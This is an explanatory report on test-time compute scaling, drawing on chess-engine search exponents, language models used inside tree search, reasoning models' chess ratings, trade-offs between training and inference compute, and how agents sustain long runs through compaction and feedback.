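The Komodo 9.3 figures come from the *Doubling of time control* thread, where the engine played 3,000 games against itself at each step. Komodo's exponent fell by almost two-thirds over eight doublings. *The New Chess World Champion*, an article from the time of Komodo 8, reports that the usual estimate of the gain from doubling an engine's speed had dropped from 50 Elo to 30 in ten years.

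Exponents for games vary more than fourfold, and the exponent for reasoning models falls within that range. A system's position on its scaling curve therefore seems to matter at least as much as whether it plays a game or answers questions.

### Why the exponents are only roughly comparable

A chess game consists of many decisions, and one bad move can lose it, so a small improvement in each decision can greatly improve the result. *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) found that OpenAI's o4-mini blundered on 11.2% of its moves at low reasoning effort and 4.2% at medium effort. If blunders are independent, its chance of playing 40 moves without one rises from 0.9% to 18%. The odds of avoiding a blunder rise about threefold for a single move but 25-fold over those 40 moves. A benchmark of single questions would show only the smaller improvement, although a question that needs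 many dependent steps can behave more like a game.

Draws have the opposite effect and make Elo gains look small, as in the Stockfish matches. In the forum thread *Elo points gain from doubling time*, the chess programmer H. G. Muller gave the example of a player that draws 90% of its games, wins 9.9% and loses 0.1%. Its score of 54.9% corresponds to a lead of only 34 Elo, the same as Komodo Dragon's gain in the table. Yet it wins 99% of its decisive games, which would mean a lead of about 800 Elo if there were no draws. Benchmarks usually have no equivalent of a draw.

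An Elo rating also depends on how well a player exploits its opponents' mistakes. In the *Doubling of time control* thread, Kai Laskos pointed out that a program with a table of perfect moves for every position might be rated below some imperfect engines. It would never lose from a drawn position, but it might not set the traps that beat weaker opponents. He withdrew his earlier general claims about the Elo gain from doubling the time control because he thought such claims made sense only under precisely defined conditions.

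Averaging over easy and hard problems distorts benchmark curves by flattening them, as it does with repeated sampling. Suppose a benchmark has three equally common types of problem, with b = 1 on each. The model has even odds of solving the first type with 1 unit of compute, the second with 100 and the third with 10,000.

| Compute | First type | Second type | Third type | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
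| 10 | 90.9% | 9.1% | 0.1% | 33.4% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 90.9% | 9.1% | 66.6% |

The odds calculated from the average rise only fourfold over this 100-fold increase, which gives b = 0.30. The exponent of 0.60 for reasoning models may therefore be lower than the exponents for individual problems.

We can check how much these distortions matter by comparing both kinds of score for the same programs. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss et al., 2024) reports tournament ratings and accuracy on 10,000 chess puzzles for AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that uses the same approach. Each program either played the move its policy network ranked highest or searched with 400 simulations.

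| | AlphaZero | Leela Chess Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament rating, policy network alone | 1,777 | 2,292 |
| Tournament rating, 400 simulations | 2,470 | 2,858 |
| Gain in tournament Elo | 693 | 566 |
| Puzzle accuracy, policy network alone | 56.1% | 88.6% |
| Puzzle accuracy, 400 simulations | 95.6% | 99.6% |
| Puzzle gain converted to Elo | 492 | 602 |

The tournament and puzzle measures differ by 29% for AlphaZero and 6% for Leela. If 400 simulations take about 400 times the compute of one network evaluation, b for AlphaZero is 0.67 in tournaments and 0.47 on puzzles, and b for Leela is 0.54 in tournaments and 0.58 on puzzles. The conversion therefore works reasonably well here, but the difference between an exponent of 0.5 and one of 0.7 may not be meaningful.

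The agreement can be worse for other puzzles and players. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) tests whether a player can find the single best move in each of 100 positions. When five people each tried 20 of them, players rated 2,400 and 2,035 both got 75% right, while one rated 2,265 got 50%. With so few puzzles per person, much of this mismatch could be chance.

### Exact rules and uncertain checks

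A chess program can compute every legal move and the exact position that follows, and it can try out and take back thousands of moves using only computation. The rules also define a win, so errors in the evaluation function can lead the search to worse moves but cannot change the result of a finished game.

Many language tasks lack some of these advantages. An assistant negotiating a contract has no complete list of possible replies and can only guess how the other side will respond. It cannot take back an email after seeing the answer, and people may disagree about whether the final contract is good. Extra thinking can then build on an inaccurate picture of the situation. Formal mathematics and programming with good tests are closer to games.

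Simulation is also much faster when a program knows the rules. Braun estimates that his chess system runs 100,000 searches in less than five seconds. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024), a language model that had to predict the rules as well as evaluate moves took an average of 729 seconds to run 2,000 searches. Braun's system was therefore more than 7,000 times as fast, though the two used different hardware and very different model sizes.

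### A language model inside a tree search

Schultz and colleagues trained a 2.7-billion-parameter model, MAV, on board positions written as text. Given a position and a move, it outputs the new position, the legal replies and an estimate of the chance of winning after each. It can therefore supply the rules, the policy and the value function for a Monte Carlo tree search.

The search rejects any output that cannot be parsed, but it cannot detect a readable position that is wrong. This was rarely a problem in chess. Even on randomly generated boards unlike those in real games, MAV produced the correct new position 99.6% of the time. MAV was not adequately trained to track Hex positions, so the search used an ordinary game program for the rules of Hex.

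The table gives ratings for different search budgets. Chess960 is chess with shuffled starting positions. Each game has its own rating scale, where zero is the rating of a basic tree search that evaluates positions by playing random moves.

| Simulations per move | Chess | Chess960 | Connect Four | Hex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,367 | 1,278 | 98 | 713 |
| 100 | 1,435 | 1,377 | 342 | 884 |
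| 250 | 1,542 | 1,432 | 428 | 1,002 |
| 500 | 1,592 | 1,506 | 445 | 1,048 |
| 1,000 | 1,633 | 1,561 | 499 | – |
| 2,000 | 1,707 | 1,602 | – | – |
| b from 100 simulations upwards | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.59 |

(Without search, the Connect Four and Hex players used a different rule for scoring moves. In chess, that rule cost 50 Elo.)

We again calculated these exponents ourselves, and they are close to the 0.60 for reasoning models. MAV's chess strength was still rising at 2,000 simulations, when its estimated rating on an external scale was 3,209. Schultz and colleagues caution that this estimate is inaccurate because the scale is for blitz games, and MAV searched far too slowly for blitz.

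The first 100 simulations added only 68 Elo to MAV in chess, compared with about 800 to Braun's system. A likely reason is that MAV had learned to imitate Stockfish's evaluations, so its first answer already reflected a good deal of search. Braun's much smaller network was also far weaker without search and had more to gain.

MAV can also search without a separate program to control it. Schultz and colleagues trained a version of the model on minimax search trees written out as text, so that it does a shallow search within a single output. In one position, the model's first choice was wrong, but it found the only winning move after looking one step further along three lines.

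The prompt sets how many moves the model considers at each position and how many moves ahead it searches. The model produced a search tree of the requested shape 99.6% of the time, and it played better with larger trees, which took more tokens. This is the closest link between game search and a chain of thought, because the model uses tokens to carry out an explicit search whose steps researchers can check.

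Both methods relied on strong game programs to label millions of training positions with accurate values. Schultz and colleagues show that a language model can benefit from search when it has a good value function, but they say that how to build one for general conversation remains an open question.

### Grandmaster blitz without explicit search

A model can also learn the results of search during training. Ruoss and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network used in language models, to predict Stockfish's estimate of the winning chances after each legal move. During play, the network chooses the move it rates highest, without looking further ahead.

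The largest version, with 270 million parameters, reached a blitz rating of 2,895 against people on the chess site Lichess, which is grandmaster level. Its training set contained 15.3 billion combinations of position and move. Stockfish had 50 milliseconds to evaluate each one, or about 24 years of searching in total. The system avoids most of the search at test time because Stockfish did so much of it beforehand.

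The rating needs two qualifications. Against other programs on Lichess, the model was rated only 2,299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that bots may punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely than people do, that people resign lost games while bots play on, or that ratings for people and bots are not directly comparable. The model also had some help from Stockfish. When the model estimated a winning chance above 99% for each of its top five moves, it could keep playing without finishing the game, so Stockfish confirmed that the position was winning and chose among those moves.

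In the tournament, the model was still 412 Elo below the 50-millisecond Stockfish it had learned from. Increasing the model's size from 9 million to 270 million parameters added 274 Elo. Deeper networks of the same total size also did better, up to about 16 layers. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that extra layers may let a network do some search-like steps internally. A model without explicit search may therefore still do some planning.

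### Reasoning models at the chessboard

General reasoning models have to keep track of the board and choose moves without special training in search. Their results vary widely across effort settings. The chessbenchllm leaderboard *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* gave these ratings for OpenAI models in late 2026.

| Model | Low | Medium | High | Extra high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 188 | 516 | 681 | – |
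| GPT-5.5 | 523 | 464 | 378 | 501 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 457 | 307 | 735 | 1,585 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,225 | 1,507 | 1,587 | 1,495 |

The 95% intervals are wide, from about ±110 to ±250, because there were only 13 to 82 games per setting. Some differences are still too large to be noise. From low to high effort, gpt-oss-120b gained 493 Elo for about eight times the cost per game, which gives b = 1.3. GPT-5.5 had no measurable gain between low and extra-high effort, although its recorded cost rose by a similar factor.

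Some of gpt-oss-120b's steep gain probably comes from following the rules better. At low effort it was rated below a program that plays random legal moves, whose rating the site fixes at 400. Its moves were legal on the first attempt 95.2% of the time at low effort and 99.2% at high effort. If errors are independent, its chance of getting through 40 moves without an illegal attempt rises from 14% to 73%. An ordinary chess engine always plays legal moves, so it has no room to improve in this way.

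How a model receives information can matter as much as its effort setting. Kolasani and colleagues had models play against an opponent that chose moves at random and found that raising effort from low to high improved scores by up to 20 percentage points. Low-effort o4-mini improved from 73% to 97% when it received the board and legal moves directly instead of having to request them with tools.

In another test, three or five copies of o4-mini ran in parallel at low effort to suggest moves, and another copy at medium effort chose the move. This worked about as well as one copy at medium effort. The extra suggestions seem to have added little without a more reliable way to judge them.

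Training can matter more than a large amount of reasoning at test time. Chessbenchllm rated the older model gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which predicts a move without reasoning first, at 1,643, higher than any of the settings in the table. In April 2026, *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) stated that, to its authors' knowledge, no language model had reached competition level in chess by reasoning in words. By November, Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort had a provisional leaderboard rating of 2,243, which the site estimates is equivalent to about 2,130 in international over-the-board chess.

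*Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) describes a stronger specialised model, QUEEN. Over seven rounds of training on the results of search, its rating rose from 1,782 to 2,697, with one temporary fall. In a 32-game test against engines, QUEEN was rated more than 450 points above Gemini and more than 600 above Sol, both at high reasoning effort. At the typical rate of 241 Elo per tenfold increase in test-time compute, closing a 450-point gap would take about 74 times as much compute, and GPT-5.5's flat results suggest that some models could not close it by using more. QUEEN was still weaker than Leela. The paper attributes this to the difficulty of expressing a chess network's knowledge in words.

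## Exchanging training compute for thinking time

A developer can improve performance by training a better model or by giving the existing one more compute on each problem. The exchange rate is the amount of extra test-time compute needed to make up for a given cut in training compute. Most estimates for language models are between one and two orders of magnitude of test-time compute for each order of magnitude of training compute. The trade works only over a limited range, and it may not work at all on the hardest questions.

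### Curves of equal performance

Combinations of training and test-time compute that give the same score form a curve when plotted on logarithmic axes. Measured curves look roughly like an L, with a short diagonal stretch between two arms. Along each arm, adding more of one kind of compute barely reduces the need for the other. If one could be traded for the other without limit, the curve would be a straight diagonal line.

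We can calculate such a curve from the Chinchilla law. A smaller model uses less compute for each token it generates, but it needs more training text to reach the same loss. The table compares Chinchilla with other models that have the same predicted loss of 1.974, calculated with the corrected constants. Both compute columns are relative to Chinchilla.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Compute per generated token |
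|---|---|---|---|
| 140 billion | 0.79 trillion | 1.1 | 2 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1 | 1 |
| 35 billion | 3.6 trillion | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| 23 billion | 9.5 trillion | 2.3 | 0.33 |
| 17.5 billion | 29 trillion | 5.2 | 0.25 |
| 14 billion | 137 trillion | 20 | 0.2 |
| 11.7 billion | 2,700 trillion | 325 | 0.17 |

Halving the model's size takes only 30% more training compute, but halving it again multiplies the training compute by another four. Below about 10.7 billion parameters, no amount of training text is enough to reach the target loss, because the loss from limited model size alone is too high. This limit produces one arm of the L-shaped curve. The 140-billion-parameter model needs more compute both to train and to run, so saving compute is no reason to choose it.

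How far thinking time can replace training depends on the technique. Without more training, searching more nodes in Hex or taking a vote among more of a language model's answers eventually stops helping.

### The first survey, by technique

In 2023, Villalobos and Atkinson compared several ways of making this trade. For each one, they estimated how far a developer could move along the curve before saving one order of magnitude of one kind of compute required more than six orders of magnitude of the other. The table gives the largest ranges they found, in orders of magnitude.

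| Technique | Training compute | Test-time compute | As systems get larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtraining a smaller model | 1.2 | 0.7 | No change |
| Monte Carlo tree search in Hex | 1.6 | 1.6 | Range vanishes near perfect play |
| Pruning | about 1 | about 1 | Range grows slightly |
| Repeated sampling, cheap checking | 3 | 6 | Range grows |
| Repeated sampling, costly checking | 1 | 1.45 | No change |

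The overtraining figures agree well with the curve above, where cutting compute per token to a fifth (0.7 orders of magnitude) takes 20 times the training compute (1.3 orders of magnitude). Villalobos and Atkinson also give an example in which 100 times the training compute cuts the compute per token to a tenth, but they had only the original Chinchilla constants. With the corrected constants, a model can be at most about 6.5 times smaller than Chinchilla and still match its loss.

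Pruning removes the parts of a trained network that matter least. In the version Villalobos and Atkinson studied, a developer deletes the 20% of weights closest to zero, resets the rest to their starting values, and trains the network again. After about ten rounds, a tenth of the weights remain. The whole process takes about 4.5 times the training compute of a single run, since each round trains a smaller network than the last. The data came from image models, and Villalobos and Atkinson suspected that the growing benefit of pruning at larger sizes was a side effect of overfitting.

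The estimates for repeated sampling come from AlphaCode's programming results. When every program could be tested, extra attempts kept helping. At small scales, three to four orders of magnitude more test-time compute could replace two orders of magnitude of training compute. Near perfect accuracy, six orders of magnitude could replace four. When the system had to choose only ten of its programs to submit, the benefit levelled off much sooner.

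They drew some rules of thumb from these results. For most language tasks that don't depend on particular facts, increasing test-time compute by one to two orders of magnitude should replace about one order of magnitude of training compute. For tasks that involve a series of reasoning steps or split into easier parts, an increase of two to three orders should replace about two. Where answers are easy to check and failures do little harm, an increase of five to six should replace three to four.

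The last of these rules is the least certain, because it extends a fitted curve over twice the range of the data and because coverage on an easier set of mathematics problems had already levelled off. Villalobos and Atkinson had low confidence in it and expected few economically important tasks to qualify, though they named hacking and chip design as possible exceptions.

Developers can combine techniques, but the savings usually overlap. In Hex, though, changing both the network's size and the amount of search gave a range nearly equal to the sum of the ranges from changing each alone. Overtraining and pruning probably don't combine well, because both work by making the model smaller. Villalobos and Atkinson expected combinations to save two to three orders of magnitude at most, unless answers were easy to check.

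The 2023 analysis gives no estimate of this tradeoff for chains of thought. Developers at the time could mostly just turn the technique on or off, which didn't provide enough settings to fit a curve. Today's models have effort settings that make the tradeoff possible to measure.

### A small model against one 14 times larger

Snell and colleagues tested the exchange directly on MATH problems by comparing PaLM 2-S* with a model that had about 14 times as many parameters. PaLM 2-S* used the best search or revision method for each level of difficulty, while the larger model answered each question once, choosing its most probable token at every step.

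A fair comparison depends on how much the developer will use the model. A model M times larger, trained on the same text, takes M times the compute to train and M times the compute for each generated token. If the developer trains the small model instead, the compute saved on training can go towards answering questions. The formula in Snell's dissertation implies that the small model can then use

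M + 3(M − 1)/R

times its normal test-time compute, where R is the number of tokens the model will generate in its lifetime divided by the number it was trained on. The 3 appears because training takes three times as much compute per token as generation. With M = 14, the three values of R in the experiment give these allowances:

| R | Extra test-time compute for the small model |
|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258 times |
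| 0.79 | 63 times |
| 22 | 16 times |

A model that generates little text over its lifetime can therefore use far more compute on each question. A model that only produces training data for its successor might fit this description, whereas a popular chatbot would have a high R.

The small model generally did better on easy and medium questions or when R was low, and the larger model on hard questions or when R was high. With revisions, the small model stayed ahead on easy questions even at R = 22, so about 16 times the test-time compute was enough to replace 14 times the training on those questions. On the hardest questions, extra test-time compute helped very little, so it was not a practical substitute for training.

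Several features of the experiment favoured the small model. It had either a reward model to guide its search or special training in revising answers, while the larger model had neither and got only one attempt. The comparison also left out the compute used to estimate question difficulty. Because both models were trained on the same amount of text, the larger one may have been weaker than the best model the same training compute could produce. On the other hand, the test-time methods date from 2024, and reasoning models are now much better at using long chains of thought.

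### Exchange rates for current models

In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) looked for the same trade-off in public test results. He grouped models by their estimated training compute and by the number of tokens they generated on a benchmark, then averaged the ten best scores in each group. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, the models with more training compute needed about 111,300 tokens in total, while those with a tenth as much needed 1.6 million.

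Ruiloba Portilla describes this as 1.4 orders of magnitude more tokens replacing one order of magnitude of training, but his two token counts differ by a factor of 14.4, or 1.16 orders of magnitude. Both figures are within the range Villalobos and Atkinson predicted for most language tasks. The lower figure is also close to the rate Jones found in Hex, where 15 times as much search replaced ten times as much training.

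At Jones's rate, replacing a 100-fold increase in training compute would take 15 × 15, or 225, times as much test-time compute. Ord has used a looser figure of 1,000 times, which would mean more than four times as much compute for each answer as Jones's rate implies.

Each token also takes more compute to generate with a larger model. If two models both follow the rule of 20 training tokens per parameter, the one with ten times the training compute has about 3.2 times as many parameters and uses about 3.2 times as much compute per token. Generating 14.4 times as many tokens with the smaller model would then take only about 4.5 times as much compute. One order of magnitude of training compute would therefore trade for 0.66 orders of magnitude of test-time compute, which is much more favourable to thinking time.

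The correction is smaller for models that activate only some of their parameters for each token. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was trained with about nine times as much compute as gpt-oss-20b, but it activates 5.1 billion parameters per token, compared with 3.6 billion for the smaller model. Each token therefore takes only about 1.4 times as much compute.

Ruiloba Portilla used these two models to compare tasks. The larger one scored higher on every benchmark at every effort setting, but the benefit of extra tokens varied widely. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained 5.15 times as much as the smaller one from the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, which tests assistants that use tools, the smaller model gained more. On harder benchmarks, the larger model tended to gain more than the smaller one, so the gap between them widens as both think longer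 and it becomes harder to replace training with thinking time. Each estimate of these gains comes from only two effort settings.

The GPQA result has other weaknesses. The groups mix models from different companies and dates, so some of the apparent effect of training compute may come from better methods. Most companies also keep their training compute secret. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that outsiders generally overestimate the compute used to train Claude models, according to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* from the Chinese technology site IT之家. His colleague Jared Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

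The exchange rate depends only on ratios, so it would not change if every estimate were too high by the same factor. But if the estimates are too high for only one company's models, some models are in the wrong group, which could change the rate in either direction.

A single figure for training compute also doesn't show what kind of training a model had. In Kaplan's comparison, GPT-4o and o1 had nearly the same loss after pretraining, but o1 scored 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capabilities and GPT-4o scored 127. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than either but scored 137, less than o1. Reinforcement learning can therefore move a model to a higher curve of equal performance without changing its pretraining loss.

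The exchange rate matters for proposals to regulate AI by limiting training compute. One proposed international agreement would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Ord worries that enough thinking time could make a model of that size perform like one trained with 10^27 FLOP. At Ruiloba Portilla's rates, this would take roughly 3,000 to 16,000 times as many tokens. Ruiloba Portilla considers this large a gain unlikely because scores level off in every period he studied, but he thinks regulators should allow for some gain when they set a limit.

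### Choosing a model for repeated sampling

The studies above mostly take trained models as given. Roberts and colleagues instead asked what model a developer should train if they already know how much test-time compute it will get. Their method, Train-to-Test scaling, chooses the number of parameters N, training tokens D and attempts k together. It adds one term to the Chinchilla law:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b + G/k^c

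Here L is the loss on a particular task, measured as the average of −log(pass@k) over its problems. The new term, G/k^c, shrinks as the model makes more attempts. With one attempt, it is a constant and the law reduces to Chinchilla's. The developer minimises L subject to two limits:

6ND ≤ training budget

2Nk ≤ test-time budget

The second limit counts the compute for one token in each of k parallel attempts. Because N appears in both limits, a larger model leaves the developer with less training text and fewer attempts. At the best size, the gain from a slightly larger model exactly offsets these two losses:

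a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b + c × G/k^c

Without the last term, this is the condition for the best Chinchilla model. The last term makes the right side larger, so the left side must be larger too, which requires a smaller N. The developer should therefore train a smaller model on more text.

For example, one pass through a 70-billion-parameter model takes 140 billion FLOP, the same as ten passes through a 7-billion-parameter model. If both get Chinchilla's training budget, the larger model trains on 1.4 trillion tokens and the smaller on 14 trillion, or 2,000 per parameter. The corrected Chinchilla law predicts a loss of 1.974 for the larger model and 2.031 for the smaller, so the smaller model is somewhat worse on each attempt. But if the larger model has a 40% chance of solving a problem in one attempt, the smaller one can match it over ten attempts with only a 5% chance on each, because 1 −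 0.95^10 is about 40%.

Oddly, a larger test-time budget allows more attempts, which shrinks the last term of the formula and moves the best model size back towards Chinchilla's. This happens because the formula adds its terms together, so going from one attempt to ten reduces the loss by the same amount for a weak model as for a strong one. In practice, the recommended amount of overtraining changed little across the budgets tested.

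Roberts and colleagues also fitted a second formula, which predicts pass@k from a Beta distribution of success rates that depends on the model's loss, so the value of extra attempts can vary with the quality of the model. The optimal amount of overtraining was even higher under this formula than under the first.

Roberts and colleagues fitted both formulas to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters, trained on roughly 50 million to 120 billion tokens. Of these models, 85 came from an earlier project, and the team trained the other 21 on far more text than usual for their size. When they fitted the formulas to the 85 alone and predicted the results of the other 21, the average error was 2.8% for the first formula and 8.4% for the second. Both formulas predicted somewhat better results than the models achieved.

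The overtrained models did better on all eight tasks. The table shows pass@k on five of them, with the same training compute and test-time compute for every model.

| Task | Best overtrained model | Best model by the Chinchilla approach |
|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 49.9% (37 million parameters) | 27.3% (455 million) |
| Simple reasoning | 57.9% (37 million) | 18.4% (901 million) |
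| Simple knowledge | 14.6% (84 million) | 5.8% (901 million) |
| SciQ (science questions) | 1.2% (37 million) | 0.22% (611 million) |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 0.14% (149 million) | 0.07% (611 million) |

The budget allowed 27 attempts with a 37-million-parameter model but only about one with a 901-million-parameter model. Scores on the science questions are very low because they measure the chance of writing the exact answer, not of picking it from a list. On SciQ, fine-tuning on the correct answers raised the scores to 66.8% for the best overtrained model and 57.6% for the other. Overtraining still gave better results after fine-tuning on all three tasks tested, though the recommended amount of overtraining was somewhat lower because overtrained models are harder to fine-tune.

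These results are convincing for small models on simple tasks with a perfect checker. The forecasts for large models are much less certain, since they extend to 10^25 FLOP of training, about 390,000 times more than the largest run in the experiment. The method also leaves out reinforcement learning and the compute needed to attend to earlier text, both of which matter for reasoning models. A system that had to choose among its attempts without a checker would gain less from a small model.

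Models may also have a minimum useful size. Ruiloba Portilla cites research suggesting that models below a certain size cannot learn rare, complex tasks even with unlimited data, because common tasks use up their capacity. Average loss could hide this problem.

Developers already overtrain their smaller models, mainly to make them cheaper to run. Llama 2 7B was trained on about 290 tokens per parameter, Gemma 7B on 857 and Gemma 2 9B on 889, compared with Chinchilla's 20. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the size of new models relative to the Chinchilla optimum has fallen by about 42% a year.

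### Dividing compute between training and use

Train-to-Test scaling takes the training and inference budgets as given. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* concludes that a developer dividing total compute between the two should usually give them similar shares.

Suppose a company spends 1 unit of compute on training and 100 on answering users' questions. If ten times the training compute lets it cut test-time compute tenfold with the same quality of answers, it can spend 10 units on each, and its total falls from 101 units to 20. By the same reasoning, a company that spends far more on training than on answering questions can reduce its total by training less and using more test-time compute.

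More generally, suppose t orders of magnitude of training compute replace s orders of magnitude of test-time compute. A small move along the curve of equal performance raises training compute by t per cent and lowers test-time compute by s per cent. At the cheapest point, the extra cost equals the saving:

t × training compute = s × test-time compute

The best share for training is therefore s/(s + t). The table applies this to several of the exchange rates above.

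| Test-time compute for training compute | Best share for training |
|---|---|
| Tenfold for tenfold | 50% |
| 15-fold for tenfold (Hex) | 54% |
| 1.4 orders of magnitude for 1 (Ruiloba Portilla) | 58% |
| 6 orders of magnitude for 3 (cheap checking) | 67% |
| 100-fold for 10,000-fold (Ord's reinforcement-learning ratio) | 33% |

(The last row covers only reinforcement learning and test-time compute, leaving out pretraining.)

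Even large differences in the exchange rate change the best split only modestly. For one share to be ten times the other, one order of magnitude of training compute would have to replace ten orders of magnitude of test-time compute, or only a tenth of an order of magnitude. The rule works as long as the exchange rate holds near the developer's current position, so the L shape alone does not undermine it.

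The curve of Chinchilla-like models shows how this works when the exchange rate varies. Suppose that training the 70-billion-parameter model takes 1 unit of compute and answering questions with it takes 10, for a total of 11. The 35-billion-parameter model takes 1.3 units for training and 5 for use, or 6.3 in total. The 23-billion-parameter model takes 2.3 and 3.3, or 5.6. With the 17.5-billion-parameter model, the total rises again to 7.7. The 23-billion-parameter model has the lowest total of the four, about half that of the 70-billion-parameter model, and splits its compute fairly evenly between training and use.

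The argument assumes that the company can predict demand before it trains the model and wants to provide a fixed level of quality. It also ignores falling hardware prices, which make later computation cheaper, and memory limits, which can slow generation more than training. Epoch AI's main concern is that a company might run out of ways to trade training compute for inference compute. If it has already made its model as small and efficient as it can, and demand keeps growing, most of its compute will go to answering questions regardless of the formula.

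Some early evidence supported the conclusion. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was generating about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Leading models at the time trained on roughly 10 trillion tokens, which took about as much compute as generating 30 trillion. This rough comparison assumes that the same model generated all the tokens.

The best balance also differs between uses of the same model. Villalobos and Atkinson expected companies to keep test-time compute low in products with many users, but to use much more for a few important customers or for their own research. A company's most capable system may therefore be a model the public can already use, run with more test-time compute than the company can afford to offer widely.

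## Long tasks: thinking beyond the lengths seen in training

Giving a model far more test-time compute than usual helps only if the model can still use it. Reinforcement learning trains a model on attempts up to some length, so much longer runs go beyond its training. How well the model performs on these longer runs matters most for tasks that take people days or weeks. Developers usually give such tasks to an agent, a language model that calls tools and reads the results in a loop until it decides that it has finished.

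### Compute extrapolation

*Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) uses the term "compute extrapolation" for improvement that continues when a model's budget exceeds the most it used on any task in training. Suppose a model never wrote more than 100,000 tokens on a training task. Without compute extrapolation, it would do no better with a budget of a million tokens than with 100,000.

Tillman chooses a reference point N such that tasks using at most N FLOP account for 99% of the training compute. Basing N on the longest training task would make it too sensitive to a single outlier, from which a model can hardly have learned much. If a million tasks take 10^17 FLOP each and one takes 10^21, N is still 10^17, because the large task uses just under 1% of the total. The percentile is taken over compute, not over tasks, so a small share of tasks can still determine N. If 1% of the tasks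 each used 100 times as much compute as the others, they would take about half of the total, and N would be the size of those large tasks.

Tillman proposes two measures. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. The slope compares performance beyond N with a curve f fitted to the results below it. At a larger amount of compute C, the slope is the number p for which

performance = f(N) + p × (f(C) − f(N))

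Suppose a model scores 60% at N and has been gaining ten points with each tenfold increase in compute. The fitted curve predicts 70% at 10N. If the model actually scores 65%, p is 0.5, and if it stays at 60%, p is zero.

A high ceiling adds little performance if the slope is low. On a log-linear curve, if the slope falls to a fraction p of its old value, an improvement that would have taken k times the compute takes k^(1/p) times. If ten points used to take ten times the compute, they take 100 times with p = 0.5. With p = 0.1, a ceiling of a million times N would add only six points in total. Tillman thinks that many methods may have ceilings between 1,000 and a million times N, or none at all, but expects the slope to fall as compute goes far beyond N.

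Tillman sees fairly good evidence that o1 and DeepSeek-R1 had no compute extrapolation, and says developers began to master it only in the year before November 2026, perhaps only in some fields. He expects high ceilings mainly in fields such as mathematics and cybersecurity, where a model can recognise partial progress.

The small models that Zavidnyi and colleagues trained with strict length limits did not benefit from thinking far beyond those limits. After training with an 8,000-token limit, Qwen3.5-4B gained nothing on AIME from budgets above 16,000 tokens, about twice the training limit.

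Outsiders can rarely measure compute extrapolation in commercial models because they don't know the task lengths used in training. If a model still improves at 50 million tokens, it may be extrapolating, or its developer may have trained it on tasks of that length. The difference affects cost, because a developer whose model doesn't extrapolate has to pay for training on longer tasks each time it wants the model to benefit from more tokens.

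### What keeps a long run going

A model can attend to only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. To continue a task past that limit, an agent has to discard or condense some of what it has read and written. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), whenever the text in context passed 130,000 tokens, the model wrote a summary to replace the earlier part. This method, called compaction, let some runs continue to 30 million tokens.

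Such totals include everything the model reads. On the software benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, 250 turns used about 16 million tokens, or 64,000 per turn, although the model could use at most 16,000 tokens for reasoning in each call. Most of the total must therefore have been text the model was reading, much of it presumably more than once, so the total is much larger than the amount of reasoning.

Compaction fails when the summary leaves out something the model needs later. A performance curve may therefore become less steep once a run is long enough to need compaction. In the ARC-AGI-3 results, what the model carried forward mattered more than its effort setting.

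Notes and files let an agent store more than a summary can hold. It can record its plan, its results and the approaches that failed, then look them up when needed. An essay on agent swarms from Pathways AI describes systems that keep large databases of text files and insert the relevant ones into the context. Choosing the relevant files is the weak point. According to the essay, Claude's memory system often brings up unrelated facts. A mistaken note can also mislead every later step that relies on it. Because notes don't change the model's weights, an agent doesn't become more skilled over a long project the way a person does.

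External feedback helps an agent tell whether it is making progress. A programming agent, for example, can run its code and read the error message. McFadyen and colleagues measured the value of one simple kind of feedback by letting models submit up to 999 answers per run. The model learned whether each answer was right in one condition, and only that the system had saved its answer in the other.

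Feedback helped most on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions that the models answered without tools. Repeated submissions added 25.2 percentage points with feedback and 9.3 without. On SWE-Bench Pro, they added 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. Feedback made no statistically significant difference to eventual success on the other three benchmarks, possibly because models could already test their work by running code on two of them.

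A model that is told when its answer is right effectively has a perfect checker, which few users have. Even without feedback, a model gets credit if any answer it submits is correct, so the curves can never fall. Scoring only the first or last answer lowered the results on most benchmarks. The effect was largest on HealthBench, a test of medical advice, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. An agent that cannot tell which of its answers is best may therefore lose its earlier gains if it runs for longer.

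### Agents at rising token budgets

McFadyen and colleagues, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models released between May 2025 and March 2026. The table compares scores at each benchmark's usual budget with scores at the largest budget tested, averaged over models and both feedback conditions. The last column shows the average gain per tenfold increase in budget.

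| Benchmark | Increase in tokens per run | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

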